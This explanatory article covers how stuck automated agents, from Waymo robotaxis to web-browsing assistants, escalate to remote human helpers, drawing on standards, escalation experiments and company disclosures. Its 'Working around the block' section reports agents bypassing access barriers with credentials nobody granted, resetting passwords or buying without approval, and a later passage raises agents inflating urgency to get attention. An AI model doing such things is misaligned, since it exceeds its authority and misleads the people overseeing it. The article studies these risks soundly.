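# How a stuck AI agent should coordinate with remote human help

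## What it means for an agent to be stuck, and how a remote human can help

Self-driving taxis, delivery robots and software assistants often work with nobody beside them. When one meets something it cannot handle, it commonly contacts a remote human. The two then have to settle who acts next, on what information, and when the agent resumes working alone.

For example, a robotaxi on a narrow street comes up behind an unattended delivery van stopped in its lane. The only way past is to cross a solid line into the oncoming lane, which the car's software does not rate as safe enough to attempt without help. The car stops and sends a request to an operations centre, where a worker opens the car's camera feeds.

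Or take a program that uses a language model to operate websites for someone and is halfway through renewing a company's insurance policy. The insurer's login page requires a code that was just sent to the customer's phone. The program has no access to the phone, so it messages the customer and stops.

The car and the program are both *agents*, automated systems carrying out a task, and both are *stuck*, though in different senses of the word. The program cannot proceed, while the car physically could but is too unsure to do so without more information or permission. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven self-driving companies in 2026 about their remote workers, likewise says those workers step in when the system cannot go on or is unsure how to.

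The *helper* is the person who answers, whatever the employer calls the job. In the insurance case, the helper is the customer. *Escalation* is passing a question or task from the agent to a human, or from one human to a better-qualified one. The *takeover* is the moment the human gains control, such as when the worker starts steering the car round the van from a desk, or the customer takes the mouse to log in. The *handback* is the moment control returns to the agent. Neither happens if the worker just confirms that crossing the line is acceptable, because the car keeps control throughout.

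### Monitoring, assistance and driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, is the usual source of definitions for road vehicles. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (the vehicle can drive itself wherever a human driver could), and distinguishes two kinds of remote help.

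In *remote assistance*, a human at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip "when the ADS [automated driving system] encounters a situation it cannot manage". One of the standard's examples is similar to the blocked lane above. A car meets unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get round them, and a human supplies a new path. In another, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a human looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The automated system does all the driving in both cases.

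In *remote driving*, the human performs some or all of the driving in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. A remote driver has the authority to overrule how the system controls the vehicle's motion. The common word for this in robotics generally is teleoperation, which SAE International avoids because writers on vehicles use it inconsistently.

Many authors add remote monitoring as the lightest degree of involvement. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing vocabularies and instead treats monitoring as part of assistance or driving, because people watch effectively only when they know what they are watching for. A remote driver has to monitor all the time, while a helper who gives assistance can often approve a manoeuvre and turn to something else. But if the helper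 tells the car that an area is drivable where its sensors had found an object, the car may disregard the object, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. The helper then has to keep watching until the car is back within its normal operating conditions.

Answering a call is also different from monitoring. SAE International gives the example of a person who can notice a telephone ringing without having been monitoring it. Likewise, a helper who responds to an alert may start out knowing nothing about the scene.

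The boundary between assistance and driving is harder to draw than the two definitions suggest. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts on the steering and brakes, and Shi and colleagues draw the boundary according to where in this process the helper's input goes. The helper is assisting if the input goes into sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The equipment the helper uses doesn't matter. A helper could turn a steering wheel to indicate that a dark patch on the road is only a shadow, and this would still be assistance as long as the vehicle processed the movement as a hint. The test also works fairly well for software. A helper who tells the insurance program which of two accounts to use is assisting, because the program uses the answer in its planning, but a helper who clicks the button is driving.

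### Waiting in a live lane

The car also needs a safe way to wait for the helper's answer. SAE International defines a *minimal risk condition* as "a stable, stopped condition" into which a person or the system may put a vehicle to make a crash less likely when the trip cannot or should not continue. The term helps distinguish SAE's levels of driving automation. A Level 3 system does all the driving within its limits but relies on a person, possibly a remote one, to step in when it issues a request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Under guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), when circumstances exceed what a driverless car's system can handle, the system brings the car into a minimal risk condition and can request remote assistance.

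Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, doubts that every waiting car passes that test. Smith (2019) describes an automated vehicle that reaches a crash and stops in its lane until someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path, which it then follows using its own sensors. He asks whether the vehicle is Level 3 or Level 4, and whether it has a remote driver. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published in December 2025 after Waymo's robotaxis stopped in intersections and travel lanes during a San Francisco power cut, argues that a car is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it awaits help or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, it is "arguably" better labelled Level 3. The reasoning seems to be that such a car depends on a human to get it out of harm's way, and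 that this dependence is the mark of Level 3.

The text of the 2021 standard does not support Smith's argument. A note to the definition allows a Level 4 vehicle to achieve a minimal risk condition by stopping within its current travel path, and the car that stops for the empty bag in the standard's example is a Level 4 car. Smith knows this, and has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the term so that not every stop would qualify. The argument is much stronger as a criticism of the standard than as a reading of it. It is also unclear whether the term fits a car that pauses for half a minute to get an answer, because the definition concerns trips that cannot or should not continue, and this car is about to continue.

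The safety researcher Philip Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car could count as dropping to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for assistance, then returning to Level 4. At Level 2 a human driver watches the road and supervises the system, so this reading would make the helper a driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* takes the opposite position, that helpers advise and the service does not rely on remote drivers. SAE's levels describe systems and impose no requirements, so whichever label is right, someone still has to plan for the case where the car is in the lane and no answer comes.

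### From notification to disconnection

When Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, looked for a published account of the whole exchange between vehicle and helper, they found none. They built one from interviews with nine people who each had at least a year's experience in the field. Five of the nine imagined a vehicle that needed remote driving and four a vehicle that needed remote assistance, and each filled in a timeline with the actions of both parties. Put together, the timelines give twelve steps:

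1. The vehicle detects a situation or problem that it cannot resolve.
2. It notifies the helper while carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that brings it to a safe stop.
3. The helper receives the notification, connects to the vehicle and assesses the scene.
4. Once the vehicle has reached a safe state, the helper takes over.
5. The vehicle may offer several modes of remote operation.
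6. The helper chooses remote driving or remote assistance.
7. The vehicle approves the choice.
8. Vehicle and helper get through the difficult stretch in the chosen mode.
9. Meanwhile the vehicle checks whether it is confident enough to drive itself again.
10. Control goes back to the vehicle at the helper's request, on the vehicle's offer, or automatically.
11. The helper watches the vehicle drive and can intervene.
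12. The two disconnect.

The experts agreed less than the numbered list implies. All four in the assistance group included the notification, but only one expert in each group had the vehicle approve the takeover. The wording also blurs SAE International's clear distinction between assisting a vehicle and driving it. The helper "takes over" at step 4 even when the choice at step 6 is assistance, during which the vehicle keeps driving itself.

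Wolf and Diermeyer leave open whether a helper who is connected and looking at the scene should request control, or whether the vehicle should enter a waiting mode by itself and stand by for commands. If the vehicle stays active until a human requests control, it might find a gap and pull away just as the helper begins to steer. Going passive straight away prevents this, but the vehicle will then miss gaps it could have used, and if every helper is busy, it will have to wait until one is free.

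How control should return to the vehicle is also unsettled. One expert proposed that the path a helper draws should include a point where the vehicle automatically resumes self-driving. Another insisted that the vehicle must tell the helper when self-driving is available again. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, no one has yet explored handing control to a helper while the vehicle keeps moving, without a minimal risk manoeuvre first.

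They also asked what the helper's screen should show. On a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary), the experts in the assistance group rated a display of who currently holds control at 2 for the period of remote operation. A separate group of 36 volunteers, who clicked through a mock-up made of street photographs, rated it at 1.47. The experts' score is probably the better guide, because the mock-up had no real vehicle for the volunteers to contend with for control.

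### Wait, carry on, resume or yield

Once it has sent its request, an agent has four choices. It can wait, as the car does behind the van. It can carry on with whatever does not depend on the answer. For example, the insurance program might fill in a spreadsheet of last year's claims, and the car might turn down a side street. It can resume after an answer, keeping control and using what the helper supplied, or it can yield control.

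An agent that gets an answer from a remote helper may resume without following it, or it can reject the answer and stay stuck. In remote assistance as Shi and colleagues describe it, the vehicle may still check, replan or override the helper's input. Smith speculated that the cars in the San Francisco jams may have rejected everything the helpers could recommend, and added that the problem has had too little attention in automated driving.

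An agent that yields control gives up its veto, though the person who takes control may not be the remote helper. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) wants first responders to have access to manual controls, with safeguards, partly because firefighters in bulky gloves may be unable to use a phone and the noise of an emergency can drown out a helper speaking through the car's loudspeakers.

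When two parties can act on the same task, they can cause faults that neither would cause alone. Suppose Ana and Ben share a hotel booking and both have it open. Ana changes the arrival from Friday to Thursday and saves. Ben's screen still shows Friday, so when he adds breakfast and saves the whole form, the arrival changes back to Friday. If Ben had saved first, Ana's save would have removed the breakfast instead. This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the outcome depends on which party happens to act first. Now suppose Ben asks the hotel whether a room is free on Thursday. The hotel says yes, but he doesn't read the reply until the next morning, after another guest has taken the room. Ben has received a *stale answer*, one that describes a situation that has since changed.

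On the narrow street, a race occurs if the car sets off round the van just as the helper, who still sees the car at rest, sends a command to reverse. A go-ahead is stale if it arrives just after a cyclist has entered the gap. Engineers can guard against races with a lease and fencing tokens. A lease is a right to command that only one party holds at a time and that expires unless the holder renews it. Fencing tokens are numbers that rise with each new lease, so a machine can refuse commands from an older one.

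Roads and software differ most in what happens during a wait. A stopped car obstructs traffic immediately, and the scene in front of the helper keeps changing. The delay can harm people who have nothing to do with the ride, as it did in Austin. An insurance renewal can often wait for hours without harming anyone, so waiting is the natural choice for the program. The danger comes when it resumes. By morning the login may have expired, the price may have gone up, or the customer may have renewed by telephone. If the customer has already renewed, a program that restarts from its checkpoint, a saved record of its progress, and submits the form anyway will buy a second policy, unless the purchase is idempotent, meaning that submitting it twice has the same effect as submitting it once.

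## Experiments on when an agent should ask for help

A stuck agent should not ask for help every time it is unsure. Even when the answer is right, asking interrupts a person and delays the task. Acting alone avoids both problems, but the agent may make a mistake. Researchers have tried several ways of getting agents to weigh these drawbacks well.

### Acting, asking or stopping

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong, and *L* the cost of the error. The helper's labour costs *h*, the answer takes *m* minutes, each minute of waiting costs *c*, and the helper is wrong with probability *r*. The agent should ask when

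*pL* > *h* + *cm* + *rL*

The last term is there because a helper's mistake costs as much as the agent's own.

Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of making a $200 error, so that acting alone costs $30 on average. The helper's labour costs $4, the answer takes 10 minutes at $0.50 a minute, and the helper is wrong 3% of the time. Help then costs $4 + $5 + $6 = $15, and the agent should ask. But if requests from other agents lengthen the wait to 60 minutes, help costs $40 and the agent should act alone. The break-even point is a wait of 40 minutes.

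The agent may also be able to stop safely and give up the task. If that costs $25, stopping is the best choice when an answer takes an hour, but asking is still better when it takes 10 minutes. For a program renewing an insurance policy, stopping safely means leaving the form unsubmitted and telling the customer so. For a car, it means reaching a minimal risk condition, which may be hard if the car is already stuck in a lane with moving traffic.

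Whether the agent should ask depends heavily on the cost of each minute of waiting. If waiting costs the insurance customer one cent a minute, an hour adds only $0.60, and asking is cheaper than acting for any wait under about 33 hours.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior language-model agent that can hand its task to a senior one, apparently a stronger model and not a person. The junior should escalate when its confidence of getting the task right falls below

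*q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

Here *q* is the chance that the senior gets it right, *γ* is the cost of escalating, and (*T* − *t*)*κ* is the cost of the junior's remaining steps. The rule includes this last term because a handover spares the junior those steps. Without it, the rule is the same as the comparison above. If the agent in the example still had $15 of computing to pay for, acting alone would cost $45, and handing the job over would be worthwhile even after an hour's wait. So an agent has more reason to hand over a job early than when it has nearly finished. In remote assistance this saving mostly disappears, because the agent still does the remaining work itself after it gets an answer.

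The paper calls the threshold myopic because it only compares escalating now with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of working a little longer and asking later with better evidence.

### KnowNo

These rules depend on the agent accurately estimating its own chance of error, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a method that checks a model's confidence against cases with known answers. KnowNo is for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

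The robot's language model proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as scores. Before putting the robot to work, the researchers run 400 scenarios with known right actions and record the model's score for the right action in each. They then set a threshold that most of those scores pass. For a success rate of 85%, the basic version of the method sets the threshold so that 341 of the 400 scores pass.

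In a new scenario, the robot keeps every action whose score reaches the threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise it shows a human the remaining actions and asks which to take. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot asks if the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9, the metal bowl cannot reach the threshold, so the robot acts without asking.

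This technique is called conformal prediction. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its right action is about as likely to pass the threshold as theirs were. The robot therefore keeps the right action at least 85% of the time, and with a helper who always picks correctly, it completes the task at least that often. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly more cautious, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular 400 scenarios they drew. The method works even if the model's scores are poor, but the threshold is then lower, so the robot keeps more actions and asks for help more often. When the researchers swapped in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model with a bias towards certain letters, the robot needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios instead of 67%, but its plans were right just as often.

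Tasks with several steps need a different calibration, because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and gives each sequence the lowest score that a correct action received at any step.

The results are now mainly of historical interest because the robots used Google's PaLM 2 model. In 50 trials with a real arm sorting toy food, the researchers aimed for 75% success with the KnowNo method and got 74%, against 38% without help. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method that keeps adding the most likely actions until their combined confidence reaches a set level. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced help by 10 to 24% compared with the other methods. But the real arm still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby.

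In the kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because it could not always carry out the plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan, that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, that the helper answers faithfully, and that new scenarios resemble those used for calibration. A robotaxi company would most want a guarantee during a citywide power cut, but a threshold calibrated on ordinary traffic would not provide one then.

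KnowNo also differs from the cost comparison in treating all failures alike. It limits how often the robot fails, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a dish. Someone would have to set a stricter target for dangerous tasks. The method also keeps the list of options short, which is not quite the same as interrupting people as rarely as possible, a goal Ren and colleagues leave for future work.

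*Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead tries to improve the model's own decision. It tested whether language models' choices matched the relative costs of an error and of escalating. The models misjudged their own accuracy, and their thresholds for escalating varied widely, so a company that switched models could suddenly find its helpers getting far more questions or hardly any. Training a model on examples of reasoning through the decision worked best. The trained model chose almost optimally at every cost ratio, including in subject areas absent from its training. This approach is more flexible than a fixed threshold, but it lacks KnowNo's guarantee, and in real use someone still has to estimate the costs.

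### Magentic-UI and CowPilot

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a lead program, the Orchestrator, assigns the steps of a task to a team made up of the user and several agents, including one that operates a web browser. A short description in plain English sets out when the Orchestrator may give the user a step, and includes an instruction to try the other agents first. The researchers settled on the wording by trying out the system informally, because they had no clear signal of when an interruption would have been right.

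The prototype was tested on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. A language model stood in for the user. One version of this simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents did. Another ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for solving each question. The simulated user commented on the agents' plan at the start, answered their questions, and supplied a final answer if they produced none.

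*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension of the same name with real people, though they were three of the paper's own authors. The agent displays its next action and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, do some steps by hand and press a button to let it resume. The agent then sees a record of what the person did, so it does not repeat the work. The test had 27 tasks on copies of common kinds of website.

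| System and model | Helper | Success alone | Success with help | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI, GPT-4o | Simulated: stronger model | 30.3% | 42.6% | Agent asked in 4.3% of tasks |
| Magentic-UI, GPT-4o | Simulated: same model with a solution plan | 30.3% | 51.9% | Agent asked in 10% of tasks |
| CowPilot, GPT-4o | Three authors | 48% | 95% | 0.73 interventions per task; 15.2% of steps |
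| CowPilot, Llama 3.1 8B | Three authors | 4% | 81% | 1.15 interventions per task; 47% of steps |

In the Magentic-UI experiments, help raised success by more than 20 percentage points, although the agent asked a question in only one task out of ten. Even if every question had turned a failure into a success, the questions would account for only about 10 points. The rest presumably came from the comments on plans and from the final answers, which the helper with the solution plan supplied in 18% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in without being asked. But real users also take time to reply, misunderstand questions and seldom have the solution in front of them, so I don't expect the bound to hold in general.

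CowPilot tested a different arrangement, in which the agent never asked for help and the person watched every step and decided when to step in. The 15.2% is therefore a share of the steps and a poor measure of the share of the person's time. A helper who has to watch throughout cannot look after ten other agents. People working alone completed 89% of the tasks. With GPT-4o they did six points better, a difference of fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, they did eight points worse than alone, although the agent spared them more than half of the steps.

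Ou and colleagues noticed people tended to intervene when the agent repeated the same invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong. Software can detect repetition without a human watching. Elapsed time is another clue. On a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's median successful run took 114 seconds and its median failed run took 237 seconds, probably because the agents in failed runs were trying one approach after another. An agent that has taken twice as long as usual has some reason to doubt that its next attempt will work.

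### Too late, too soon or not at all

Agents often carry on after they have seen enough to know they are stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on software repair tasks in environments with a fault. Some faults were permanent, and others cleared up after a few attempts. Each agent did the same tasks with and without a tool for escalating to a human.

In 4,344 pairs of runs with a permanent fault, agents without the tool gathered sufficient evidence of the fault 98.6% of the time, on average within eight steps, but then kept going. Agents with the tool were much more likely to stop once they had the evidence, but were no better at diagnosing the fault. This suggests that agents without the tool lacked an accepted way to stop, which a developer can easily provide, more than they lacked information.

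The tool also led to some unnecessary escalations. In ten runs, the fault was temporary and the environment recovered after two failed calls, but the agent escalated anyway and submitted no repair. Nine of the ten came from one model, Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Two failed calls are weak evidence that a fault is permanent, and a third try would have taken very little effort.

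*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises agents both for failing to ask necessary questions and for asking irrelevant ones, because a test that penalised only silence would reward an agent for asking about everything. Each task contains several blockers, which are gaps that the agent can close only by asking. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. For example, if a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions, three of which are relevant and together resolve two blockers, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and Ask-F1 is about 0.55.

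If the agent asks two relevant questions about the same blocker, both count in its favour, even though the helper has to answer twice. A question that prevents a $2,000 error earns no more than one that prevents a $2 error. The helper is again a language model, which compares each question with a list and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". This makes the test repeatable, but it leaves out waiting time and the helper's own errors, which both matter in the cost comparison.

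*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an AI agent handled chats and human workers could step in as part of their ordinary jobs. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that workers had handled from start to finish. When the system escalated a chat because of a technical limitation, the chat took 19.1% longer, but customers' ratings and the rate at which they came back to try again were about the same. When it escalated because the customer had become upset, the chat took 40.8% longer, and the worker was much less able to restore the quality of service.

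So asking for help late can be worse than getting a slow answer. The simple formula treats the helper's chance of failure as fixed, but in these chats it seems to have grown while the agent kept trying. Some of the difference may be because upset customers had harder problems to begin with.

Outside benchmarks, an agent may also have to find its own helper. Sage runs the AI Village, where several AI agents share a group chat and pursue goals over weeks. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview with the project's founder, reports that four agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in San Francisco that drew 23 people. The event needed humans on site, and Schiavo recounts in *PRIMARY HOPE* seeing a post about it on 17 June and volunteering, mostly out of curiosity.

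*My pitch for the AI Village* argues that the project is more realistic than most benchmarks because agents can recruit people. It reports that most of the agents' plans fail because the agents do not realise the limits of their abilities. An agent that does not know it needs help will not ask at the right time, however well it weighs the pros and cons of asking. These are anecdotes about a few agents, with no comparison group, but they fit the miscalibration that *Act or Escalate?* measured.

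### When the human interrupts

The human may also start the exchange. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests six language models on web tasks during which the user sends a new message that adds, revises or retracts a requirement. In the insurance case, the customer might ask for flood cover as well, change the level of cover, or drop an extra that the agent has already selected. Retractions can be especially awkward because the agent may have to undo an earlier action, and websites do not always allow that.

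An agent that pauses only to ask its own questions would not have satisfied the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI for an hour. Most of them changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. One complained that the system seemed to have a fixed idea of what to do and did not adapt when the participant added an option. Four wanted to correct an earlier step and have the agents run again from there, particularly if they had not been watching when the error happened.

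### Working around the block

A stuck agent that neither asks for help nor stops may look for a workaround. If the insurance program cannot get the login code, it could reset the customer's password or search the computer for a saved one. Either might finish the renewal, but the customer hasn't agreed to these steps. Mozannar and colleagues warn that agents may buy things without approval or send freedom of information requests to government agencies. System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, have also described agents that got past an access barrier using credentials nobody had given them for the task.

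An agent that compares benefits and harms may favor such a workaround, because it sees a high chance of completing the task and may give little weight to harm to others, such as the owner of the account. One response is to prohibit workarounds regardless of that comparison. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document that will guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it.

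Under this rule, some tasks will fail that a harmless detour would have completed. The agent must also distinguish deliberate restrictions from faults. A page that does not load is usually a fault, so the agent should try again, while a request for a login code is a deliberate restriction. An access-denied message could be either, because an administrator may have meant to keep the agent out or may have made a mistake in the settings. The agent then has a good reason to ask, as a person with the right authority can settle the matter.

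Magentic-UI can prompt its user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The user is entitled to solve it, but the program then continues using the site. It is debatable whether this respects the website's rule or gets around it with a human's help.

Magentic-UI combines fixed rules with a model's judgement to decide when the agent must ask for approval. Its developers marked each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always needs the user's approval to upload a file, but never to scroll. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask. This protects the user against a bad decision by the agent, provided the user reads the request.

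### Tired helpers and automatic approval

The main worry about asking often is that helpers will get tired and start approving everything. The Magentic-UI study offers a little evidence that people object more to unnecessary questions than to being asked at all. Six of the 12 participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves. But five wanted more questions when the task was vague, and two preferred to get several questions in one interruption.

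One participant noticed that the agents were looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway. This suggests that people easily let things pass, but an hour with a new tool cannot show how they behave after months of approving actions. CowPilot's design could make the problem worse because it carries out an action unless the person objects within five seconds, so a helper who has stopped paying attention approves every action by default.

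Fatigue also changes the cost comparison. In the example at the start, the helper was wrong 3% of the time and help cost $15. If a stream of trivial questions raised the error rate to 12%, the expected cost of the helper's errors would rise from $6 to $24, bringing the total cost of help to $33. Acting alone would cost $30, so it would be the better choice even if the wait for help were only 10 minutes.

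Schiavo suggests that if people respond to agents only in emergencies, agents will have an incentive to present everything as high-stakes, but is not certain that this incentive has any effect. If it does, a queue that puts urgent requests first would stop working, because agents would label every request urgent.

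## Waymo's remote assistance: the car asks and keeps control

Waymo's robotaxis ask remote helpers questions but keep control of the driving. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, wrote to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026 that a slow or mistaken helper does not make the car unsafe, because the car decides for itself whether to follow the advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, gives reason to doubt this. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, asked a helper about it, got the wrong answer and drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating.

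### From question to answer

Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The cones might close the lane or only shift it to one side, so the car asks a remote helper which lane they close.

McNamara writes that cars also ask for help when they could confidently proceed, as an extra precaution. Nobody watches the car until it asks. Waymo's software then assigns the request to an available helper certified for that type of request, and helpers can open only the tools they have passed a test on. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle.

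Only Waymo's most experienced helpers, the Event Response Team, handle collisions, dealings with the police and towing. They can also give the car some guidance as part of this work. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A helper in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

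The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The helper may answer with a fact, such as that the left lane is closed. The helper can also request a particular lane or propose a path, which might cross a private driveway that the car would normally avoid.

While it waits for help, the car keeps control and looks for its own solution. Smith wrote in 2025 that he did not know what a Waymo car does during this wait. McNamara's letter only partly settles this, because it leaves open how long a car may stay stopped in a live lane before it has to find a better place to stop.

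The answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the helper's review of the scene. The car then follows the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it. In one video from the 2024 post, a helper suggests a path, but the car detects a cyclist who will soon be in it and waits. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the helper proposes that it merge back onto the road, and it does. The helper then returns to a general pool and may next help a different car.

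If advice does not get the car moving, Waymo may send a crew to retrieve it by hand. Waymo also has a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. McNamara writes that nobody has used the tool outside training. By the test Shi and colleagues propose, the tool may be closer to remote driving than the rest of the system, because the helper chooses a movement instead of informing the car's planning. Waymo does not count it as remote driving, and it is much more limited than the direct control that Tesla's helpers can take.

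### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the helpers, including the whole Event Response Team, work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

These figures put a rough limit on how much help the cars can get. With seventy people on duty at all times, the team supplies 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week, so helpers can spend at most 106 seconds on each trip, on average. If the average request took 30 seconds, the team could handle three or four per trip, with no time left between requests. The real number could be far lower. A team large enough for an ordinary week can still be too small when many cars request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

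Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for that figure and for the proportion of cases in which the human's input changes the car's plan. All seven withheld how often helpers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office. McNamara calls the figures trade secrets and adds that the number of requests would reveal little about the cars' performance, since the cars resolve most requests themselves.

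That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but it does not apply to publishing how often human input changes the plan, because that figure leaves out requests that cars resolve alone. Without it, outsiders cannot work out how often advice matters, let alone how often it is wrong.

Motional, another robotaxi company, did publish a breakdown of its remote interactions by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This doesn't show whether its cars now need less help overall, because a share can also fall when other kinds of request become more common.

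### Why late answers are normal

McNamara writes that the cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests before a helper answers. Answers therefore often arrive too late to be useful, and the cars need a routine way to handle them.

For example, a car stops behind a delivery van and requests a path around it. Six seconds later the van drives off, and the car follows it. Two seconds after that, the helper, who has been checking the oncoming lane, sends a path that goes into that lane to pass the van. If the car treated the path as a fresh instruction, the help would create a new danger.

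Withdrawing the question as soon as the van leaves would prevent most of these cases. But with a one-way delay of 0.15 seconds, the answer and the withdrawal can still cross during a window of 0.3 seconds. The helper may send an answer up to 0.15 seconds before the van leaves, so that it arrives after the van has left, or may press the button in the 0.15 seconds before the withdrawal reaches the screen. If cars made one request per trip and this happened to one request in a hundred, it would happen more than 500 times a day. The car must therefore be able to recognize an answer to a question it has already settled, for example by a number on each request.

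Waymo's median delay is 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the difference a safety risk, and cites research in which a delay of 0.3 seconds could make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

The helper's thinking time probably matters much more than network delay. A cyclist at 15 mph covers about 1.3 metres in the 0.2 seconds that a round trip to the Philippines adds, but 54 metres in eight seconds while a helper studies the scene. A helper can avoid most of this problem by looking at the live picture again just before answering, but not if they form an opinion early and then spend several seconds drawing a path.

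The median also doesn't show how long delays can get in the slower half of transmissions. Markey asked for worst-case delays in his letter, but Waymo gave none in its reply. Waymo did say that helpers must escalate if the delay becomes significant, and that a car without a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over.

### What the companies say about bad advice

The other companies' letters describe similar safeguards. The table leaves out Tesla. The companies reported the safeguards themselves, and they gave the delay figures to the senator or his staff.

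| Company | If nobody answers or the connection fails | If the advice is late or unsafe | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | Truck follows advice only if and when it can do so safely | Not given |
| May Mobility | Not given | System blocks expired commands; car can reject, adjust or delay advice | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
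| Motional | Car moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops | Car checks its surroundings at the moment of execution | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Car comes to a safe state | Car overrides input that could create a risk | 200 ms |
| Waymo | Car finds a place to pull over | Car delays or rejects the suggestion | Median of 150 or 250 ms |
| Zoox | Car can pull over by itself | Car does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality | 333 ms at worst |

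*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that a truck's safety should not be affected if a remote helper fails to respond for any reason, because the truck can carry out a safe manoeuvre. This plan suits a freeway with a shoulder to pull onto. A robotaxi following the same rule could still block the road, since it may have nowhere to go when it is behind a van on a narrow street.

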